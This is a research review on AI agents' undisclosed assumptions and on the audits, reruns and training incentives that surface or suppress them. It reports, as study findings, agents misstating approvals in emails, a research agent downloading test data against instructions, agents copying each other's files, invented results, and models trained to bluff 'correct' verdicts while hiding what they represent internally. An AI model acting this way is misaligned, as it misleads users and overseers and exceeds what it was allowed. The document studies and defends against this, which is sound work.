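Claude Opus 5.5 was more selective in tagging values as assumed when it could ask about the ones it tagged. Excluding materials, it tagged 7 of its 44 correct specifications and 2 of its 3 wrong ones as assumed. The third wrong specification had a unit error in a value tagged as stated, so an engineer who checked only the assumed values would have missed it.

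When GPT-6.1-Sol could ask questions without restriction, it got 50 out of 50 correct, but 45 of its 59 questions were about complete briefs. Yang and Wang didn't check whether the brief already answered each of these questions, so some may have been reasonable. Limiting questions to tagged items eliminated all 45, but the agent got three fewer correct results. Each time, it had tagged the crucial item as assumed but didn't ask about it.

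Yang and Wang raise the possibility of requiring the agent to resolve every assumed item that would change the design, but they haven't tested this. Such a requirement could bring back much of the burden. In the run with limited questions, the agent had also tagged a non-material item in 21 of its 44 correct specifications.

### What automatic rules missed

The system also had 13 fixed rules for rejecting faulty specifications, such as those with no force or with supports that leave the part free to move. To test the rules, Yang and Wang inserted faults into correct specifications. The rules caught 145 of the 148 faults of the kinds they were written for, but only 21 of the 226 that changed the problem the engineer wanted to solve. They missed every force multiplied by 1,000, every change to the amount of material and every reversed force, since a part with its load pointing the wrong way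 is still a valid engineering problem.

Comparing the specification with the brief worked better. In a later analysis, a program flagged any number in the specification that it couldn't trace to the brief by simple arithmetic. Across all the main conditions and both models, it flagged 12 of 32 wrong specifications and 11 of 332 right ones. This would give an engineer far fewer false alarms than the tags, although it missed most of the errors. In 5 of the 12 wrong specifications it flagged, the flagged numbers were correct and the error was elsewhere.

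The results depend heavily on the researchers' judgements. They wrote the briefs, and one of them decided which disputed specifications were acceptable. The other judged 41 disputed cases without knowing which condition they came from and agreed with the first on 33. The perfect score with free questions relied on an oracle that held the correct specification and could supply the missing facts even when none of the agent's suggested answers fitted. The study measures how well tags separate right specifications from wrong ones, but because no engineers took part, it doesn't measure how often a reader would use the tags to catch an error.

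### Stated assumptions in research reports

Another 2026 study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues), seems to suggest that stating an assumption can make an answer worse. It tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The team first studied how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. The original questions most often lacked a limit on scope, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, using a framework called UNDERSPEC-DR.

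With all these details removed, scores for meeting the original request fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. A user could therefore check every source and still not notice that the report answered a different question.

Wen and colleagues used a language model to classify how the agents responded to the gaps. These are the percentages for questions with all the details removed:

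| Agent and benchmark | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B, ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B, ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu-8B, DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
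| Tongyi-DR, ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi-DR, DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

Most runs showed no awareness that details were missing. But in three of the four conditions, each of which removed different details, the runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than the unaware runs.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was serious. This selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose 80 questions have a mild gap that lowers the score by 10 points, 20 have a serious gap that lowers it by 50, and stating an assumption has no effect on the score. If agents state assumptions for 10% of the mild gaps and 60% of the serious ones, the runs with stated assumptions lose an average of 34 points, while the unaware runs lose an average of 14.

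The comparison also pools different agents and benchmarks, and reports stated assumptions much more often on DeepResearch Bench than on the others. No one could reply to a stated assumption, so the scores leave out the main benefit of stating one. A fair test would compare the same reports with and without the stated assumption and let readers respond.

An agent can recognise a gap and still handle it badly. One question was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When the name was replaced by "a fungus", the agent said it was covering two interpretations and wrote about both worm-trapping fungi and structures in mushrooms. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Giving a second figure for the mean income takes only a sentence, but covering two subjects in a report leaves less space for each. An agent writing a long report may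 do better to cover the most likely reading fully and mention the alternative near the top.

### Whether readers use the flags

An agent that flags an assumption leaves the reader to check it, and the reader may skip the flag. The agent could then follow a disclosure rule while its users remained as likely to be misled as before.

Research on general warnings gives this objection some support. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) advises against showing regular users the same statement about AI errors at every prompt, because they may find it unhelpful or dislike it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some of the warnings described changes that earlier writers had disliked, such as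 making political opinions seem more extreme. The writers still endorsed the AI text, but they may have read the warning and decided that the clearer prose was worth it, rather than ignored it. Neither result concerns a flag that identifies a particular number and gives the alternative figure.

An older experiment comes closer to that situation. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), 18 people analysed data with three AI tools. One was an ordinary chat tool, and the other two presented the AI's assumptions as items the user could edit. People felt more in control with the editable versions and found it easier to check the work. But in 31 of 108 attempts, they declared a task finished while it still contained an error. They did so 13 times with the chat tool and 10 and 8 times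 with the two editable versions, a difference that could easily be chance.

Individual participants' experiences suggest that a flag is more useful when the evidence appears beside the assumption and each choice is easy to change separately. One participant tended to accept assumptions they couldn't edit but looked critically at those they could. Another was working with a list of Korean dramas in which some had the genre "Unknown", a disguised missing value. They noticed and corrected the problem because the tool showed summary statistics for each column next to its assumptions. Several people avoided making changes because the tool would regenerate later steps and discard their earlier edits.

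A stricter approach is to make readers respond. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses a quiz about the assumptions behind an AI's plan, and the "Next" button works only after the user has considered at least one step. This takes time even when the plan is sound, and a user in a hurry could choose the easiest step. An agent that requires a response should ask about the assumption that matters most.

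The agent can find that assumption by ranking its flags by their effect on the result. Suppose it reports an average order value of €80 for active customers in the north, based on four doubtful readings. The figures are invented:

| Reading chosen | Result under the alternative | Chance the alternative is right | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Active" means status A | €64 | 0.3 | €4.80 |
| Orders of exactly 0 are cancellations | €72 | 0.2 | €1.60 |
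| Negative amounts are refunds | €79 | 0.2 | €0.20 |
| Orders dated 1 January 1900 fall outside last year | €80.20 | 0.5 | €0.10 |

Next to the result, the agent should state how it interpreted "active" and 0, and it should list its other assumptions at the end. As with questions, ranking assumptions by uncertainty alone would put the dates first, although they are a minor matter. Keeping only a few notes next to the result also prevents minor ones from hiding the important ones.

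In the engineering study, the effects of wrong readings varied widely. One wrong reading made the part 164% more flexible under the intended load, and another left the load with almost no support. A wrong load size hardly changed the best shape. The source tags did not show these differences.

But ranking by a single number can hide a problem. In Yang and Wang's tests, three wrong specifications produced parts that used 3% to 10% more material than the brief allowed. Judged by stiffness alone, these parts looked like a small improvement, because they were 0.7% to 2.5% stiffer than intended. An agent should therefore compare the readings on everything the user has set a limit on, including cost and material, and rank each flag by its largest effect.

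## Detecting assumptions that an agent did not disclose

A flag covers only the choices that the agent noticed and decided to mention. To find the others, the user, a colleague or a second agent has to audit the finished work. The auditor starts by listing every choice in the code and looking for what justifies it. The auditor then compares the agent's trace with its answer, reruns the calculation under the other readings of each convention, and repeats the whole job to see whether the result changes. The last step is to test the audit by planting conventions with known meanings and counting how many the auditor finds.

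### Listing the choices in the code

Suppose an agent reports that active customers in the north (status A) spent an average of €80 per order last year. Its program looks like this:

```python
orders = orders[orders.region == 2]
orders = orders[orders.date.dt.year == 2025]
orders = orders[orders.amount > 0]
orders = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
orders = orders[orders.status == "A"]
print(orders.amount.mean())
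```

The auditor lists each filter, recode, merge and default, then checks whether the request, a document or a statement in the report settles it.

| Choice | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Region 2 is the north | Data dictionary |
| Region code 9 is not the north | Nothing |
| Only orders from 2025 count | Request |
| Orders dated 1 January 1900 are from another year | Nothing |
| Orders of exactly 0 don't count | Nothing |
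| Negative amounts don't count | Nothing |
| Orders without a customer record don't count | Nothing |
| Status A means "active" | Report |
| Empty amounts don't count | Nothing |

Six lines of code contain nine choices, six of them undisclosed. The first line makes one documented choice and one undocumented one, because keeping region 2 also discards code 9. Two of the choices don't appear in the code because they are defaults in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. A merge keeps only matching rows, and an average skips empty cells. Printing the number of rows before and after each step helps expose such defaults.

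*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) automates much of this step. A language model assigns every line of a script either to a decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing charts, and the software rejects any attempt that omits a line. The model also divides the written report into claims and links each decision to the claims that describe it, and a decision with no linked claim is classed as "silent".

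The method found 3,946 decisions in 223 analyses of whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 204 by agents and 19 by human teams. That is about 18 decisions per analysis. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent, or one or two per analysis.

That figure may make the reports look more complete than they were. From the text of the reports alone, the method recovered only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Many reports probably alluded to a choice in too little detail to identify it. A silent decision is not always a silent assumption, because the request or the data dictionary may have settled it. ForkSCOPE compares the code only with the report, so an auditor has to check the request and the data dictionary separately.

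Starting from the code works better than starting from a checklist. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) sorted the choices in its agents' analyses into 21 fixed categories, but about a third of the 1,120 choices fitted none of them. The same approach of starting from the output itself also suits charts. *Lexara-RF* (2026) describes a program that extracts the filters, groupings and other choices from each chart an agent draws. A language model then scores whether the accompanying text mentions them.

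The final script doesn't show what the agent tried first. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of a health insurance analysis. Leaving out scans in emergency departments brings the estimated effect to a 7% reduction (p = 0.03), and then keeping only continuously enrolled members brings it to 9% (p = 0.01). Each exclusion may be defensible, and an auditor would find both in the code. But the auditor couldn't tell from the code that the analyst had seen weaker results before adding them. The paper calls this "invisible forking" and warns that AI-assisted analysis leaves no auditable record by default. The auditor therefore needs the agent's trace as well as the script.

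### Comparing the trace with the answer

For each undisclosed choice, the auditor searches the trace for where the agent made it. A line such as "zeros are probably cancellations" shows how the agent interpreted the zeros and is evidence that it had doubts. Such lines can be common, as they were in Gemini 3 Flash's traces on the Ambig-DS tasks.

Comparing the report with the trace can also reveal false justifications. If a report attributes an interpretation to the data dictionary but the trace shows that the agent never opened that file, the justification is false even if the interpretation is right.

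In a long job, an agent can treat as fact something that an earlier step only assumed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks for this in the records of agents that work together. Its program estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then picks one of nine labels for how the agent used them. One label, "unverified adoption", applies when an agent treats an assumption, example, estimate or unverified claim as established fact. If one agent writes that 99 may mean "no answer" and the next writes a filter for "the no-answer code 99", the second step should get this label.

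Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a business version of the same problem. In a simulated meeting, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that qualification, the customer database listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount had been approved. An auditor who read only the email would have no reason to doubt that claim. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

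### What agents leave out of their replies

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether private reasoning leads agents to tell users more. They required customer-service agents to use a tool before every step to write notes that the customer couldn't see. Across five models and three kinds of task, the notes had no consistent benefit. For example, GPT-4.1's chance of succeeding in two independent attempts fell from 63% to 52% on retail tasks but rose from 31% to 41% on airline tasks.

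In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the system could only cancel the whole order. An agent without the tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. An agent with the tool listed the customer's requests in its notes, then asked why they wanted to cancel without mentioning the restriction, and the customer confirmed.

To test whether the missing information caused such failures, the researchers paired 214 failed runs with successful runs on the same tasks. In each failed run, they rewrote the last message the agent sent before it first changed the company's records, then let the conversation continue from there. The agents used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1.

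| Added to the agent's message | Wrong first changes that became right | Failed tasks that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words without new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed run's own private reasoning | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Facts that the successful run had told the user | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning from a successful run that used the tool | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Telling the user the missing facts nearly doubled the share of corrected first changes compared with padding, but it barely affected how many tasks eventually succeeded. The facts most often missing were corrections of a customer's false belief and rules limiting what the customer could do.

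The second row matters most for an audit. The failed run's own reasoning helped little more than padding, so in many cases it probably didn't contain what the customer needed. The hose example fits this explanation, because the agent's printed note doesn't mention the whole-order rule either. An auditor who compared only that note with the reply would find no discrepancy, so they would also have to compare the reply with the company's policy, as they compare code with a data dictionary.

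A short instruction to disclose such facts before the user decides partly remedied the problem. With compulsory notes, it raised success from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, both of which are now old models. Without the notes, the gains were under three percentage points.

### Hidden and misleading traces

Some AI companies give users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. An auditor can then rely on the code, the tool calls and the files the agent opened, but these show what the agent did, not what it considered.

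Even a complete trace doesn't prove why an agent made a choice. The trace contains reasoning that the model wrote, but the model may have chosen its interpretation for a different reason, such as a habit from training. Self-reports that developers train a model to write have the same limitation.

The auditor can test a stated reason by removing its source. Suppose the agent writes in its trace that it read 99 as "no answer" because of a comment in an old script. If it reads 99 the same way in several new runs without that script, the comment probably did not determine the reading. The reading may still be correct, but it has less support than the agent claimed. Tool calls are more reliable evidence than reasoning, because the harness can record them independently of the model.

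### Rerunning with the other reading

An audit may find more undisclosed choices than are worth discussing. Rerunning the program with each choice changed shows which ones affect the results. Treating 99 as a real income instead of a missing-value code raises the mean income from 40 to 51.8, so that choice belongs in the report. How the program handles orders dated 1 January 1900 barely affects the average order value.

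The auditor should first run the original program unchanged and check that it gives the reported figure. Otherwise, a later difference might come from a new version of the file or the software.

Changing one choice at a time is cheap, but the effect of a choice can depend on the others. These are the results for the income file under two readings of 99 and two readings of "average":

| | 99s left out | 99s included |
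|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 51.8 |
| Median | 39 | 43.5 |

The reading of 99 moves the mean by 11.8 but the median by only 4.5. An auditor who tested it with the median might decide it was minor. Testing every combination avoids this problem but soon requires many tests, since six two-way choices have 64 combinations and ten have 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to change each choice separately, then test combinations of the few with the largest effects.

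A "multiverse analysis" runs a study under many defensible combinations of choices. Agents have made this much cheaper. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tried a version of it in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, using 20 published studies based on SEER, a US cancer registry. Their agents first reproduced the published findings. In the main method, the agents then listed up to 20 choices per study, proposed alternatives, and changed one choice at a time. Six AI analysts, each a different combination of model and method, together flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings as depending heavily on a choice.

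One of the researchers, who has medical expertise, examined ten of the flagged cases closely. In seven, the alternative only slightly qualified the original conclusion. In two, it was less defensible than the original choice, and one case remained open. If those ten are typical, most of the 55 flags are harmless. With only ten cases, though, the true share that would remain open could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

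One of the rejected alternatives involved a local convention. A study of bone cancer selected patients using the registry's "Bones and Joints" category. The agent instead used the codes for tumours located in bone, which sounds equivalent but added 3,974 records. Survival then appeared to have improved significantly in later decades, contrary to the published finding. After consulting the registry's manuals, the researchers judged that the agent's selection was probably less defensible. Rerunning an analysis can show that a choice affects the result, but someone still has to check which choice is right.

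For 41 of the 55 findings, only one of the six analysts raised the problem. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the analysts complement each other. Scattered false alarms would produce the same pattern, and the expert's review gives that explanation some support.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, put more effort into screening the alternatives. In their system, one agent proposes alternatives, a second judges whether they are valid before anyone has seen a result, a third runs them, and a fourth reviews the code. For ten studies from a management journal, the first agent proposed 1,857 alternatives and the second rejected 281 as invalid. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's own definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another definition. The median cost was $56 per study.

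The code reviews found five problems serious enough to block a result and about 40 other major ones. For example, one agent built a placebo test, which should show no effect, in a way that let the true effect contaminate it, and the output would have looked plausible. Rerunning an analysis means writing new code, which can also contain silent mistakes.

### Repeating the whole job

A rerun tests only the alternatives that the auditor thought of. Giving the original request and files to fresh agents can reveal others, because the agents may interpret them differently without being prompted to. Differences between their results suggest an ambiguity.

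Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run may pick the same reading even when another is possible. If there are two possible readings and each run independently picks the less common one with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* runs agree is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of the less common reading | Ten runs all agree | Runs needed for a 95% chance of disagreement |
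|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 82% | 149 |
| 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

The last row is the most serious limit, since runs of the same model can share a default.

In Gao and Xiao's study, for example, 150 Claude Code agents answered six questions about trading in a large US share fund from 2015 to 2024, and all 150 fitted a trend line. In an earlier study with similar questions, 58% of human research teams measured relative changes, which none of the agents did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which favours a trend line. Still, running more of the same agents would not have revealed the other method.

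The question about trading volume shows how repetition can reveal an undisclosed assumption. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. A user who received a single report would have seen only one of these results.

Repeated runs would have exposed this ambiguity more reliably with some models than with others. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares, so ten runs with the same tendencies would all agree less than 1% of the time. But 34 of 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models counted shares, and ten such runs would all agree about 75% of the time. Models from the same company can also differ. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents using Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of statistics, while every agent using Opus 4.6 chose another.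 An auditor who can do ten runs should therefore divide them among several models.

The runs also have to be independent, because agreement that comes from copying isn't evidence of which reading is right. When Gao and Xiao let AI reviewers comment on each analysis, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80% to 99%, largely because they copied those reports. In early trials without isolation, agents had found and copied each other's files.

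The wording of the request can also affect the result. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents tested a fixed hypothesis on one of three datasets. Some got neutral instructions, and others were told to look for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference. An auditor should therefore reuse the user's words and not tell the new agents which result to expect.

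### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Runs can disagree for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Of Bertran and colleagues' 4,946 runs, an AI auditor rejected a third for problems such as inventing results or answering the wrong question. The remaining runs still reached opposite conclusions, often through different but reasonable statistical methods. An auditor looking for misread codes has to compare the steps each run took as well as the final numbers.

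One way to detect an undisclosed assumption is to group the runs by each choice and see whether the spread of estimates shrinks. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Among agents that used the same measure, it spanned at most 0.25 points, so the choice of measure explains nearly all of the spread.

It is not always so clear which choices caused a verdict. Balaji and colleagues looked for the choices that best accounted for the agents' verdicts about soccer referees. The method for calculating standard errors ranked first, and the treatment of players without a skin-tone rating and of the middle skin-tone category also ranked near the top. The last two are decisions about what a value in the file should mean. But the most important choices together explained only 26% of the variation in verdicts when tested on runs left out of the calculation.

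Repetition can also test how complete a report is. The auditor gives new agents the data and every choice that the report states, then checks whether they reach the same figure. Bertran and colleagues did this with one human team's documented method from the soccer study, and the agents' estimates clustered around the team's result. Scattered estimates would have meant that the description omitted an influential choice. Liu and colleagues found such omissions in their cancer studies, where 47 of the 420 claims that their agents failed to reproduce came from analyses that the papers and documentation hadn't fully specified.

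Like other repetitions, this test can miss an assumption that every agent makes. If the report doesn't mention the 99s but every new agent also drops them, the figures will match and the report will look complete.

### Testing the audit with planted conventions

An audit may find nothing because the agent made no undisclosed assumptions or because the auditor missed them. A tester can measure how often the auditor misses them by planting conventions with known meanings in the data. For example, the tester might replace some incomes with 88, record privately that 88 means "refused to answer", and leave the code out of the data dictionary. An agent then analyses the file, and the auditor checks its work without knowing about the planted code.

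A planted code counts only if the agent acted on an interpretation of it without saying so, because an agent that asks about the code or flags it has made no hidden assumption for the auditor to find. The tester should also include codes that the dictionary explains, to measure how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

Suppose 20 planted assumptions qualify and the auditor finds 14. Its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%, so the test can't distinguish an auditor that misses half of all silent assumptions from one that misses a sixth. If the auditor finds 56 of 80, its recall is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 59% to 79%.

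Ma and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 100 records of simulated office work, 44 of which contained a planted failure. For each finding, the auditing model had to fill in a fixed form naming the point where the failure occurred, the path that led there and the rule it broke, and citing the steps that proved it. A program then checked whether each citation pointed to a real step in the record. For comparison, the same model also audited the records with a simple prompt and wrote its findings as free text.

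| Auditor | Planted cases reported | Other cases with a finding | Findings with traceable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed form | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | 80 of 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 of 44 | 42 of 56 | 42 of 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, fixed form | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6, fixed form | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, fixed form | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 21 of 28 |

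The form hardly changed how many planted cases GPT-5.6 Sol reported, but it made the findings much easier to check. A finding can cite a real step and still misinterpret it, so Ma and colleagues separately assess whether the cited steps support the claim.

An audit for silent assumptions could use a similar form. A finding about the order file might read: "Line 3 leaves out 310 orders of exactly 0. The request, the data dictionary and the report don't mention them. Including them lowers the average from €80 to €72." The user can check each statement without repeating the audit.

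### Scientists with an audit agent

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much a good record helps an auditor. Their research system saves every query, result and version of the code in an organised history. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. They repeated the test with different selections of claims and with the records of two other research agents.

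The auditor's score combined precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full history and 0.268 with the report alone. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without the history the auditor must have failed to flag most of the altered claims, since a report's text may show no sign of its errors.

Most of the altered claims that Queen and colleagues describe were wrong numbers, which an auditor can check against the record. One alteration was more like an undisclosed assumption. They edited a report by one of the other agents to remove a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was still in the record, scattered across several experiments. An auditor has nothing to look up when a sentence is missing, so an audit for silent assumptions should start from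 the code instead of the report.

In a second experiment, eight people had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved history and an audit agent that could answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | With history and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
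| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as a fourteenfold improvement. Each group had only four people and the first group had a single match, so the true ratio could be very different, although the direction is clear. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the saved history, because the same people had both. The 19 unmatched findings in the second group may include real errors that nobody planted.

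The audit agent also found a real problem. During the protein work, the research system had downloaded the test data despite an instruction not to. An audit traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the version saved before that round and continued with tighter restrictions.

### Planted failures and natural ones

A detector that finds most planted mistakes may find a smaller share of the mistakes in real work, because planted mistakes tend to be easier to notice than natural ones. The fixed rules in Yang and Wang's engineering study had a similar weakness. They caught nearly all the faults they were written for, but few of the faults that made the result differ from what the engineer wanted.

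Guo and colleagues found that BLADE's flags were much less reliable for failures that occurred naturally than for one group of failures that researchers had injected. They tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs of both kinds to see if it could find the decisive error, meaning the first mistake whose correction would have saved the run. In the injected group, a decision that BLADE flagged as a misuse of earlier information was the decisive error 59.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% for unflagged decisions. For natural failures, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%, so a flagged decision was still about twice as likely to be the decisive error, but about seven in eight flagged decisions were not.

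These figures combine "unverified adoption" with three other kinds of misuse, so they don't measure how well BLADE detects assumptions in particular. They also can't measure how often it would flag successful runs, because every run had failed.

Checking more steps didn't reliably improve accuracy. BLADE examined 13% to 23% as many links between steps as an exhaustive check did, and it located the decisive error at least as accurately in three of the groups tested. An auditor with limited time can therefore start with the choices that feed directly into the result.

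### Judge error and false alarms

Most of these audits use a language model to decide whether a report discloses a choice or whether an alternative is reasonable. That judge can overlook the same assumptions as the agent, especially if both use the same model, because it may not recognise them as choices. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both one of the analysts and the auditor. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 26% to 48% of those by the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, but the design can't rule out favouritism. Using a different model as the judge and having a person check a sample of its decisions reduce this risk.

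A judge can also flag too much. GPT-5.6 Sol reported problems in 33 of the 56 records without a planted failure, though some of those problems were probably real. In a later batch of repaired workflows, Ma and colleagues had to review each of 30 findings that went beyond the planted failures before they could class 28 as genuine failures of some kind and two as unproven leads.

Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when silent assumptions are rare. Suppose a program contains 18 choices, as in the soccer analyses, and an average of 1.5 are silent. A judge that catches 90% of the silent choices and wrongly flags 10% of the others would average 1.35 correct alarms and 1.65 false ones per program, so more than half of its findings would be wrong. If each finding includes the line of code, the documents searched and the result under the other reading, the user can dismiss a false one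 in a few seconds.

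## Training agents to ask and to disclose

An audit finds undisclosed assumptions only after an agent has made them. Training could make them rarer, but it can also encourage them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Graders usually score the finished answer, which gives the model little reason to ask a question or mention a doubt.

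### Why guessing pays

Suppose an agent in training has to calculate total sales for customers in known regions, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that region code 9 means "unknown". The grader gives 1 point for the correct total and 0 for anything else. Treating code 9 as "unknown" earns 0.6 points on average. Stopping to ask earns nothing, because nobody is there to answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader gives either full marks or none, and none for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade this way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether an agent's software fix passes a set of tests. The paper argues that adding tests of honesty won't change much while the main benchmarks penalise uncertainty.

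Its proposed remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). If an agent has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t* / (1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the 60% guess about code 9 has an expected score of −3.

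Right-or-wrong grading penalises questions, but flags don't affect the score. A correct total earns 1 point and a wrong total earns 0, whether or not the agent states how it read code 9. A lucky guess also scores the same as sound judgement, a weakness that Elfeki and colleagues point out in most agent benchmarks.

Guessing is rewarded even more when the grader can't check the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a computer program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward *b* without any check, while answering "buggy" earned *r* only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, it earns *pr* on average for honestly reporting a buggy program and *b* for calling it correct. The model should therefore stay honest when *pr* is greater than *b*.

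One of their models found a valid input 73.5% of the time, so the reward for the honest verdict had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Across seven sets of experiments, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the predicted threshold ended in collapse. Runs below it usually collapsed, unless the model improved at the honest task quickly enough. In one of the logic experiments, a simple program could still read the right verdict from the collapsed model's internal activity, so the model still represented the verdict but had stopped reporting it.

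### Preference data before 2025

An earlier explanation for silent guessing concerned the comparisons used in training chat models, in which people choose the better of two replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that these comparisons favoured answers that assumed one reading of the request. A person who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a clarifying question that hasn't yet led to one.

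Their alternative was to judge each reply by how the conversation turned out. Suppose five people ask a question about football, and three mean the American game while two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three. Asking which game each person means, then answering accordingly, can satisfy all five, so asking ranks higher. If both replies satisfy the same number of people, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages needless questions.

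Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated users and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With their labels, the models' answers matched the users' expected answers 4% to 5% better than with ordinary preference labels, and the models decided when to ask 3% more accurately. The experiment shows that looking one exchange ahead helps. It doesn't show why the commercial models of 2024 guessed, because the researchers had no access to the labels used to train those models.

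### What happens to behaviour that the reward ignores

If the reward ignores flags, training might remove them, leave them alone or change them unpredictably. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found mostly unpredictable change. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit when its attempt had failed, then trained it with rewards for correct solutions only. They repeated the second stage 20 times.

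The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. The average admission rate was 63%, close to the 68% before the second stage, so the reward had not steadily suppressed admissions. Chance differences during training had a large effect. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten training runs continued from the same saved halfway point ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

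The same thing happened to a phrase unrelated to honesty. When the researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when, the phrase's frequency later ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that an instruction with a visible trigger, such as "flag every code that the data dictionary doesn't list", might survive later training better than "mention any doubts".

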